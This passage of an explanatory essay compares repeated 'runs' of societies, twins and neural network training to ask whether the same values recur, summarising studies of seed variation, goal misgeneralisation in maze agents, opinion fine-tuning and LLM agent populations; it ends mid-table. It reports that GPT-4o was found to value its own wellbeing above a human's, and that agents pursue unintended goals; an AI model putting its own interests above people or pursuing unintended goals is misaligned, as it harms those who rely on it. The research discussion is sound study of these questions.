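People can agree on broad principles while increasingly disagreeing about particular practices. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions from the World Values Survey, which has repeated many of its questions around the world since 1981. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread in each of seven survey rounds.

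The spread between countries tended to grow over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about personal freedom and obedience. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. The overall trend was much weaker. The standardised effect of time on a country's distance from the global median was only 0.05, and divergence slowed over the years.

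Meanwhile, countries in the same region became more alike. The standardised association between being close on the map and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Similar wealth predicted similar values more strongly throughout, with an association of 0.59 in the last round.

This looks like the compounding the sceptic feared, but the divergence could also be temporary, with countries following the same path at different times. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises along the same S-shaped curve in two countries, one 20 years behind the other. The gap between them could grow from 10 percentage points when the leader has just begun to change to 46 at its widest, then shrink back to 10 as the follower catches up, so someone who stopped measuring halfway would see only divergence.

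Jackson and Medvedev's comparison of Canada and Hong Kong could fit this pattern. Both became about twice as rich between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew by half, but acceptance also grew by about half in both places. Australia and Pakistan fit the pattern less well because they moved in opposite directions. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

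In either case, the countries had different religions, laws and histories throughout, so they were not re-runs. The questions also cover means as much as ends. Two people who both want children to flourish may disagree about obedience because they expect it to have different effects.

National averages also hide disagreement within countries. A country split evenly between strict and permissive citizens will look moderate on average, although hardly any of its citizens are. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with more internal disagreement tended to be closer to the global median, and found no general trend in the amount of disagreement within countries.

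### Twins as repeated childhoods

Identical twins raised together come closer to a re-run than two countries do, because they share their genes, their parents and their year of birth. Fraternal twins share the same things except that, on average, they have only half of the genetic variation in common. If h² is the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and c² the share that comes from the surroundings twins have in common, the simplest model gives

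r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = h²/2 + c²

where r is the correlation between twins. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this model to thousands of American twins who had given their opinions on 28 subjects, including the death penalty, school prayer and divorce. On an overall index of conservatism, identical twins correlated at about 0.64 and fraternal twins at about 0.42. The model then puts h² at 0.44 and c² at 0.20, which leaves 0.36 for everything that makes identical twins differ.

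Politics is typical in this respect. Tinca Polderman and colleagues reviewed fifty years of twin studies in 2015 and found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits of all kinds.

Heritability (h²) and the remainder describe differences between people in one population, so neither measures how firmly genes fix a value. If genes made everyone love their children equally, there would be no variation in that love for heritability to describe. Heritability also changes with the surroundings. If American upbringings became more alike and the non-genetic variation in the index halved, its heritability would rise from 44% to 61% without a change in anyone's genes.

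The remainder is called non-shared environment. It includes the influence of friends and teachers, but also measurement error and accidents of brain development before birth, like those in clonal animals. The non-shared share averaged 0.53 for the 28 subjects taken individually, compared with 0.36 for the index, probably in part because combining many answers cancels out careless ones.

The correlation between identical twins is more useful than heritability for thinking about re-runs. A correlation of 0.64 means that identical twins typically differ 60% as much as two unrelated people from the same population, since √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. If a fifth of the variation in the index were measurement error, the twins' actual opinions would differ about 45% as much. People with the same genes and the same parents therefore seem to end up with considerably different opinions, though within a range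 that other Americans would find familiar.

Twins are not independent runs, however. They talk to each other, which may make them more alike, or they may cultivate their differences. The split between genes and family is also uncertain. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect their politics, the model overestimates the role of genes. But spouses tend to share political views, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the model assumes and leads it to underestimate the role of genes.

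### States that arose twice

The rise of states in the Americas is the nearest thing to an independent second run for whole societies. People reached the Americas from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed, and had very little contact with the Old World until 1492. Farming, cities and kings then appeared in both hemispheres.

The archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven early civilisations in *Understanding Early Civilizations* (2003): Egypt, Mesopotamia, Shang China, the Maya, the Inca, the Yoruba of West Africa, and the Aztecs and their neighbours. All had rulers, steep class divisions and ways of extracting food or labour from farmers. Trigger also found that people in all seven believed that gods kept the world going and that humans had to sustain the gods with offerings. Art styles and ideals of how to live varied freely. Egyptian officials admired quiet self-control,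 while Aztec men won honour by taking captives in war.

Trigger's seven societies are fewer than seven independent runs. Egypt traded with Mesopotamia, and the Aztecs and the Maya drew on a common Mesoamerican tradition. The useful comparison is between the hemispheres, which gives two runs. If a belief had only two equally likely forms, two runs would match half the time by chance. Trigger also chose societies that had formed states, so all of them would have whatever a state requires. The settlers of the Americas had the same human genome as everyone else and may have brought some religious ideas from Asia. The hemispheres also faced different pressures. Mexico, for example, had no large domestic animals to pull ploughs or carry loads.

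In 1519, people from one hemisphere entered a society that had developed in the other, which provided evidence that no survey can. Hernán Cortés wrote to the King of Spain that Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, was as large as Seville or Córdoba. He praised its markets and the order in its streets, but the human sacrifices in its temples horrified him. His verdict is not a clean cross-utility score, because he wanted the king to value the city and approve of its conquest. Most surviving records of what the Aztecs thought of the Spanish date from after the Spanish had destroyed the city.

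## Neural networks trained again with a different seed

Engineers can train a neural network hundreds of times, keeping the training data and the scoring rule the same and changing only the seed, whereas the separate histories of the two hemispheres gave human society two runs at most. The first studies of this kind measured ordinary skills, such as naming the object in a photograph. As with Lenski's bacteria, the runs matched closely on what they had been scored on in training and differed on other things.

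### Equal scores and different habits

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes underspecification, in which the data doesn't determine which habit a network learns, from structural failure, in which learning the wrong habit raises the network's score. For example, one network learned to recognise skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Every run should pick up a habit like that, but runs should differ when the data doesn't determine the habit. Repeating the training can therefore help to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

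D'Amour and colleagues trained an image-recognition network 50 times, starting from different random weights each time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated versions averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

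Another of their tests comes closer to attitudes. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times on the same text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, training it further on the narrower task of judging how similar two sentences are. For each of the 100 resulting models, they measured how much more similar it rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender far more than others, although all of them did the main task about equally well.

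This design also separates the effects of the two seeds. The published statistics imply that about 30% of the variation in reliance on gender came from the original training seed and about 70% from the fine-tuning seed. This split is rough because there were only five original runs.

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen had found an even wider spread, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

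All 100 copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random weights of a small final layer and in chance events such as the order of the examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that failed badly treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, while the more successful ones used its syntax. Later researchers found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, an imaginary map on which height is a network's error and training moves downhill. Separate basins are what one would expect if the two groups were alternative stable states.

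However, some apparent differences between runs come from which examples happened to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Correcting for the choice of test examples reduced these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08, so real differences accounted for about 7% of the variance between runs of the smaller model and about 86% for the larger. McCoy and colleagues' range of 0% to 66.2% is far too wide for this effect to explain, but a study that reports differences of a point or two needs the correction.

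### A yellow line in a maze

Unlike these networks, the agent that Di Langosco and colleagues used in 2022 pursues a goal. They trained it to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It generally went to the gem. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed a flaw in the experiment. The agent's image of the maze was so small that the line vanished from it about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They rebuilt the test with pure colours and small mazes without dead ends. This also cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and observe them in more than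 10 million episodes.

The agents came in five batches of 100 and one of 512, and within each batch only the seed differed. The seed determined both the network's starting weights and the agent's training mazes, so the two varied together. Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compared them to genes and environment.

After training, each agent ran through the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects. Its preference for an object was the share of mazes in which it reached that object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes crosses the other by accident. When the second object was invisible, this happened about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated 80% as a full preference. They measured competence by how many steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, compared with about 96 for one moving randomly.

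In the first batch, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several competent ones had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

Their proposed explanation depends on how the agents see. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either of those channels. The table shows which channels each object is visible in against a black background.

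| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

A green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training to an agent that uses only the green channel, so the agent goes to it. An agent that uses only the red channel cannot detect the green line and goes to the gem. With a red line, the agents' choices are reversed. Training rewarded the use of both channels equally, so which one an agent came to use depended on chance.

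The first batch had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, which may be why the red and green lines gave such different results. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds, the two results were much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels.

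If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because it can hardly see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a regression to predict the second preference from the first. The prediction accounted for 56% of the variation (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75). They had expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

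The explanation fitted another batch of agents less well. These 100 agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel, so they had to use that channel. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in the red channel, so all the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead they split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why. The colour channels therefore explain much of the variation between seeds, but not all of it.

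To look for rare outcomes, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. It might have relied on the blue channel, where a yellow line is invisible, although at least two other agents very strongly preferred blue lines and neither matched Agent-439 in this test. Another agent, which unusually liked purple lines, did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour.

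Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched these results for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something. Still, Agent-439's preference held over 1,000 mazes, so it is a real property of that agent. How often such agents arise is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. If the rate is 1 in 512, training three agents gives about a 0.6% chance of getting one. Studies of large language models often use three seeds.

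### When a detector becomes a value

If an agent cannot see the red line, its choice of the gem reflects what it can detect and doesn't mean it rejected the line. We don't know which object it would steer towards if it could tell the two apart. Perhaps all the agents sought the same thing, whatever had ended their training episodes with a reward, and differed only in how they recognised it. The same difficulty arose with the clonal fish, since two sisters could want food equally but differ in where they judge it safe to swim.

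Giving the agents better information could help separate recognition from values, because it should remove only the differences in recognition. An experimenter could train the agents a little longer in mazes that contain both objects and reward them equally for reaching either. Going to the nearer object would then be the best strategy, so the agents would have a reason to notice both. The experimenter could then place the objects at equal distances and test whether the agents still had their earlier preferences.

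A detector can turn into a value, though. The taste for sweetness began as a way of detecting calories. People who have learned this may still enjoy and keep buying a drink that they know is artificially sweetened and has hardly any calories. The maze agents had no way to learn what red or green stood for, so nobody can say whether they would still have wanted it afterwards. Their behaviour is good evidence that equally successful runs can make different choices, but only weak evidence that the runs had different values.

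### How language models separate and come together again

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one, across a great deal of text. This task leaves much less open than reaching a yellow line, where either colour or shape could be what matters, because every passage has one best set of predictions, the true probabilities of what comes next. If two runs both found it, they would make identical predictions for text of that kind.

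Real models fall short of this, and Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart their different runs are. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two models give the possible next tokens s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the divergence is

Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If one model gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 and "milk" 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5, it is about 0.53 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text. They compared five runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found four phases.

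| Phase | Training steps | Similarity between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little, and all tokens remain about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | How common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | To use the preceding words |
| Slow reconvergence | After 2,000 | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | To make better use of long passages |

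The third phase is surprising because the models' predictions moved further from each other even as they kept getting closer to the true probabilities. For example, suppose two models at first predict words based only on how common they are. One then learns what usually follows "cup of", and the other learns what usually follows "once upon a". Both have improved, but their predictions now differ for both phrases. The predictions become similar again when each model learns the other phrase.

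Runs of larger models converged faster, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. The runs agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than at the start, when every model treated all tokens alike. Statements about what is good or worth having depend heavily on nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the overall average may overstate how much the runs agree on such statements.

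An average over tokens can also hide a disagreement that matters. If two models differ by 3 bits on the one word that states a verdict and agree on the other 999 words of a passage, their average divergence is only 0.003 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues found similar later phases in runs of BERT, and broadly the same four phases when the models had to pick out grammatical sentences. But they used only English text, and even their largest model is small by current standards. They also cautioned that the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was still rising during the early steps and may have affected the first phases.

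### Pretraining, fine-tuning and luck

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions and good responses. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated whether models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning, and how much they depend on the seed. They measured 32 biases, each by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one with a misleading element. To test for anchoring, they asked the model how much of a budget it would allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1.

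Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which are normally fine-tuned on different instruction data. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. They treated each model's scores on all the biases as coordinates, so they could measure the distance between any two models. The fine-tuned models should cluster by pretrained model if biases come from pretraining, and by instruction data if biases come from that data.

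| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score approaches 1 when each model is much closer to its own group than to the other. The pretrained model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, and Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by others. They concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. But 0.104 is a low score, meaning that two models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than two with different pretraining. That leaves plenty of variation that other sources, including the seed, could explain.

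Changing the seed affected biases somewhat more than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and strong with another. Itzhak and colleagues averaged each bias over three seeds and compared the averages with the biases of the developers' own fine-tuned versions. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Differences between the fine-tuning methods may have lowered these correlations.

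OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training text, so "pretraining" here covers all three. Itzhak and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining, which would have been very expensive, but D'Amour and colleagues' five BERT models show that the pretraining seed can matter even when the text and design stay the same. Only some of the biases resemble values. Favouring one's own group is close to a value, but being swayed by an irrelevant number is an error.

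### Training on opinions with three seeds

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that trains models directly on opinions. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Liu and colleagues took questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They reworded the questions to produce more examples and mixed the two groups' answers in 11 proportions, from 0% to 100%.

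Their agreement score is the number of questions on which a model gives the first group's majority answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's. A model that gives the Democrats' majority answer on 60 questions and the Republicans' on 40 scores 0.6. A score of 0.5 means the model agrees with both groups equally often.

Training used up to three methods, always starting with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy example answers. The order of the other two varied. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to give a chosen answer a higher probability than a rejected one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several answers to a question, and training reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

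For the party questions, Liu and colleagues ran every sequence of methods with three seeds on each of three pretrained models. The seed changed the order of the examples, the starting values of the added weights they trained, and the answers the model produced during GRPO. For each of the 11 mixtures, they calculated the standard deviation of the agreement score over the three seeds. The root mean square of these 11 standard deviations was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence of methods.

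These differences are small compared with the effect of the training data. In supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, the variation between seeds was 0.042. Changing the examples from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic moved the model's score from 0.00 to 0.99.

This is the most direct evidence here that a re-run of training can reproduce expressed opinions, but it covers only the last part of the process, because every run of a given model began from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. The agreement score can also hide differences between runs. If one run's answers match the Democrats' on the first half of the questions and the Republicans' on the second half, and another run's do the reverse, both runs score 0.5 even though their answers differ on every question. Comparing the runs question by question would reveal such differences.

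Llama's agreement score was 0.72 after supervised fine-tuning on 60% Democratic examples and 0.26 after fine-tuning on 40%, so a 20-point difference in the examples produced a 46-point difference in the answers. Slightly different training pressures could therefore lead to considerably larger differences between runs, at least on questions that the training covered.

Liu and colleagues also found strong path dependence. They prepared versions of Llama with scores from 0.00 to 0.99 and then trained them again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version to about 0.5. DPO on a balanced mixture left the versions close to where they had started, and one that started at 0.00 reached the middle only when about 70% of the new examples were Democratic. With GRPO, that version stayed on the Republican side even when all the new examples were Democratic,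 probably because GRPO learns from differences in reward between a model's own answers, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer produces almost none.

Models with similar preferences could also differ in how easily those preferences were reversed. Liu and colleagues undid half of the change made by the last stage of training. Among models that were Democratic after two stages, those that had started out Republican switched 59% of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, compared with 1% for those that had been Democratic from the start. The agreement score did not capture this difference, much as measuring the fitness of two bacterial clones did not show which would evolve further.

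Changing the format of the answer options casts doubt on whether the scores measure values at all. Training and testing both used numbered options. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so models trained on mostly Democratic answers tended to give Republican ones. When they replaced the numbers with letters, the effect weakened. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to favour the numbers that went with one group's answers. Like the red or green channel in the maze, the number was an accidental feature that worked as well in training as the intended one. The scores may therefore be consistent between seeds partly because the models learned to favour the same numbers.

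### Do more capable models want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that language models' stated preferences become more similar as they become more capable. They compared 23 models using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and required it to say which it preferred. They repeated the questions with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

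They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Utilities of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models also had circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in less than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues sampled.

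Each model then had a list of 500 average utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists by cosine similarity, which equals the correlation if each list averages zero. Models with higher MMLU scores had lists that were substantially more similar to each other, including models from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that pretraining on overlapping data caused this.

The rise could partly come from better measurement. If two models' true utilities have a correlation ρ, random error reduces the measured correlation to

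ρ√(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of variation in each list that are not error. Suppose that ρ is 0.9 for every pair of models. Two weak models with r at 0.5 would appear to correlate at 0.45, and two strong ones with r at 0.95 would appear to correlate at about 0.86. The strong models would look as though they had converged although nothing about their values differed. Mazeika and colleagues' own results make this plausible, since the weaker models were less decisive and more often circular in their choices. Measuring every model twice would give an estimate of r and allow a correction.

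Liu and colleagues' result about the order of options suggests a related problem. They tested three ordinary instruction-tuned models as well as their own, and reversing the options changed about half of the answers on average, compared with other versions of the questions. Asking each question in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, prevents a habit of choosing by position from being mistaken for a preference. But a model that always picks the first option then appears indifferent between all outcomes, and its list of utilities will not resemble any other.

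Outcomes that mention the model itself are also hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If another model also put its own wellbeing first, cosine similarity would count the two models' utilities for that item as agreement, although each preference would favor a different system. It is similarly ambiguous whether parents who all love their own children share the same value.

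Agreement about 500 familiar outcomes is also weak evidence about the worlds that the models would make with great power. Two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still imply different ideal worlds, as the comparison between nations showed. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether stated preferences carried over to freer choices by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities describe more than how models choose between "A" and "B", though the open questions still tested only what the models said.

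### Shared text or shared pressure

If capable models do have similar utilities, one explanation is that they learned from much the same text. Another is that they faced similar pressures, which would lead any system trained to be capable and helpful to these values, whatever it had read. The second explanation would be much more interesting for the question of re-runs.

Most of the evidence favours the first. When Liu and colleagues kept the model and method the same but reversed the opinions in the data, the answers also reversed, so the method alone did not determine them. Itzhak and colleagues found that models were more alike when they shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models trained on the same text with different seeds became more alike. However, none of these experiments changed only the pretraining text.

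Models can also share data indirectly, by training on each other's output. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite opinions answer mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and word puzzles, then trained smaller student models on the answers. The students slightly adopted their teachers' opinions, though none of the tasks asked for opinions. The agreement scores of students with opposite teachers differed by an average of between 0.015 and 0.056, compared with 0.628 for the teachers themselves. The effect appeared with every kind of task, so models could grow more alike in this way without reading the same opinions.

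Similar post-training could also explain why the models' utilities are similar. Developers generally want assistants that are polite, useful and reluctant to cause harm, and more capable models may have had more of this training. Mazeika and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of this training from the effect of the pretraining text. Comparing models that have only been pretrained would help, because if their utilities were just as similar, post-training could not be the main reason.

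A stronger test would be to train models of one design, in several sizes, on two separate bodies of text, with several seeds for each size and text. If the text is responsible for the models' agreement, models trained on the same text should agree more than models trained on different text, whatever their size. If the pressure to be capable is responsible, this gap should close as the models get larger. The two bodies of text would have to express different values, and books by different people may still share most of their values. An experimenter could therefore edit one body of text, for example so that its characters and commentators consistently admired obedience and thought little of independence.

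For a language model, text and pressure are hard to separate completely, because pretraining scores it on how well it predicts the text. People who already had human values wrote that text, so when two such models agree about what is good, they may both have copied the answer from it. If so, their agreement is evidence that copying is fairly reliable, which is encouraging for engineers who want AI systems to have values like ours. It is poor evidence about the sceptic's second run of evolution, which would have no human text to copy.

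## Populations of AI agents that influence one another

In most of the seed experiments, each network trained alone on data that its own output did not affect. When AI agents learn from one another, one agent's output becomes part of what later agents encounter, so small differences between runs could grow, as they do in some models of feedback and lock-in. Researchers have begun to repeat experiments with interacting agents, mostly using agents built from a large language model (LLM) whose weights stay fixed while its instructions or memories change.

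These experiments record what agents do, so it is easy to mistake a strategy for a norm or a value. An agent that gives half its money to anyone who has been generous to others is following a strategy, a rule for choosing actions. The strategy is part of a norm if the agents also expect it of each other, and *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers who study norms among language models need to make such expectations observable. The strategy reflects a value only if the agent would still try to be generous when doing so no longer benefited it.

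### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game of giving. Each agent starts with 10 units. Each round pairs the agents at random, and one of each pair, the donor, chooses how many units to give up. The recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds and never meet the same partner twice, so they can benefit from being generous only through their reputation. A donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. If everyone always gave everything, agents would finish with 30,720 units on average.

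The richest half then survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies and join the next generation. A run lasts ten generations, and all its agents use the same model.

With five runs per model, average wealth rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in every run for GPT-4o. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations grew richer and then crashed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that newer models lean towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, though in the iterated prisoner's dilemma rather than the donor game.

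Runs of the same model also differed. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, where first-generation donors gave on average 44% and 47% of their resources. In the other three, they gave on average 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggested that a population which starts below some threshold of generosity will inevitably end in mutual defection.

An early difference could last because the first survivors' strategies become advice for the next agents, whose strategies become advice in turn. If enough of the founders give generously and withhold from misers, generous agents end up richest and pass on their strategies; otherwise, the misers end up richest.

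Five runs are too few to establish that success depends on a threshold of first-generation generosity. If that generosity made no difference, the two failed runs would be the two least generous by chance one time in ten, and Vallinder and Hughes proposed the threshold after seeing the results. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The first-generation average also covers 12 rounds of play, so it reflects the luck of the pairings and the agents' reactions to each other as well as their starting strategies. To separate these effects, an experimenter could restart one failed run and one successful run many times from their founding strategies, as biologists do with frozen bacteria.

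Differences in wealth also exaggerate differences in generosity, because donations compound. If every donor always gave 44%, agents would finish with about 240 units on average. If every donor always gave 54%, they would finish with about 550. Populations with fairly similar strategies can therefore look very different on a graph of resources.

The prompt told every agent to maximise its own final units, so generosity was a way of following that instruction. The runs produced different strategies and possibly different norms, but this is not evidence that the agents' values differed.

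*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) varied the initial beliefs of agents that share a lake. The experimenters gave them either altruistic beliefs, such as that they should preserve the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, and ran ten trials per condition. In a harsh environment, populations built from some of the models collapsed early whichever beliefs they started with, because the agents could not adapt. This shared outcome reflects the limits of the models and is weak evidence that the agents came to want the same things.

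### Selection and the model's own bias

Vallinder and Hughes considered another explanation for the differences between models. Claude might tend to write strategies a little more generous than the ones it reads, and GPT-4o a little less generous. Donations would then rise or fall even without selection. They saw signs of this but did not test it.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that such a test requires. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds, and they differ only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). Each agent starts with 1,000 units and earns 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output costs 1 unit. When an agent goes bankrupt, the model rewrites the prompt of one of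 the five most profitable agents, and a new agent starts with the rewritten prompt. The control is a neutral condition without money, in which rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replace two other random agents each round.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The table gives averages for the first and last rounds, and the number of founding agents that still had descendants at the end.

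| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Founders with descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. With ten runs this could be chance, but it could also come from the model's tendency to write longer and more careful instructions. Someone who had run only the first market would have attributed its 57-point gain to selection, but that market ended 27 points above the neutral condition. In the second market, selection worked against any such tendency, and accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition.

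Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody penalised it. This model makes more mistakes when it writes less, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. The same side effect should appear in every run that uses this model, because the link between short answers and mistakes exists before selection starts.

Runs with the same penalty produced very similar behaviour, even though each run had its own founding prompts. Every population penalized for using tokens ended less accurate than every population penalized for errors. In eight of the ten runs that penalized token use, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which differed from run to run.

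The agents inherited a habit of giving short answers. This was not a plan for making money, because they never learned how the market paid, received no feedback and had no memory. An instruction such as "You are a silent calculator" also doesn't show that an agent would choose silence if it could choose its own instructions. The agents affected each other only by determining whose prompts the model copied. The payment rule stayed the same whatever they did, so the market's rewards could not change as they might if, for example, cheap wrong answers drove customers away.

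### What an average over 100 runs can hide

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, repeated their simulations far more often. They prompted three models to write strategies for three games with either a collective or a selfish attitude, and had each model turn its strategies into code. In the public goods game, players can contribute to a fund, which is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much.

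A population of 512 simulated users then chooses among the six combinations of model and attitude. In each generation, every user compares payoffs with one other user and may copy that user's combination. Copying depends only loosely on success. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, a user has about a 52% chance of copying someone who earned 0.1 more. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each for every game and group size. In the table, welfare is 0% for the worst total payoff the game allows and 100% for the best.

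| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
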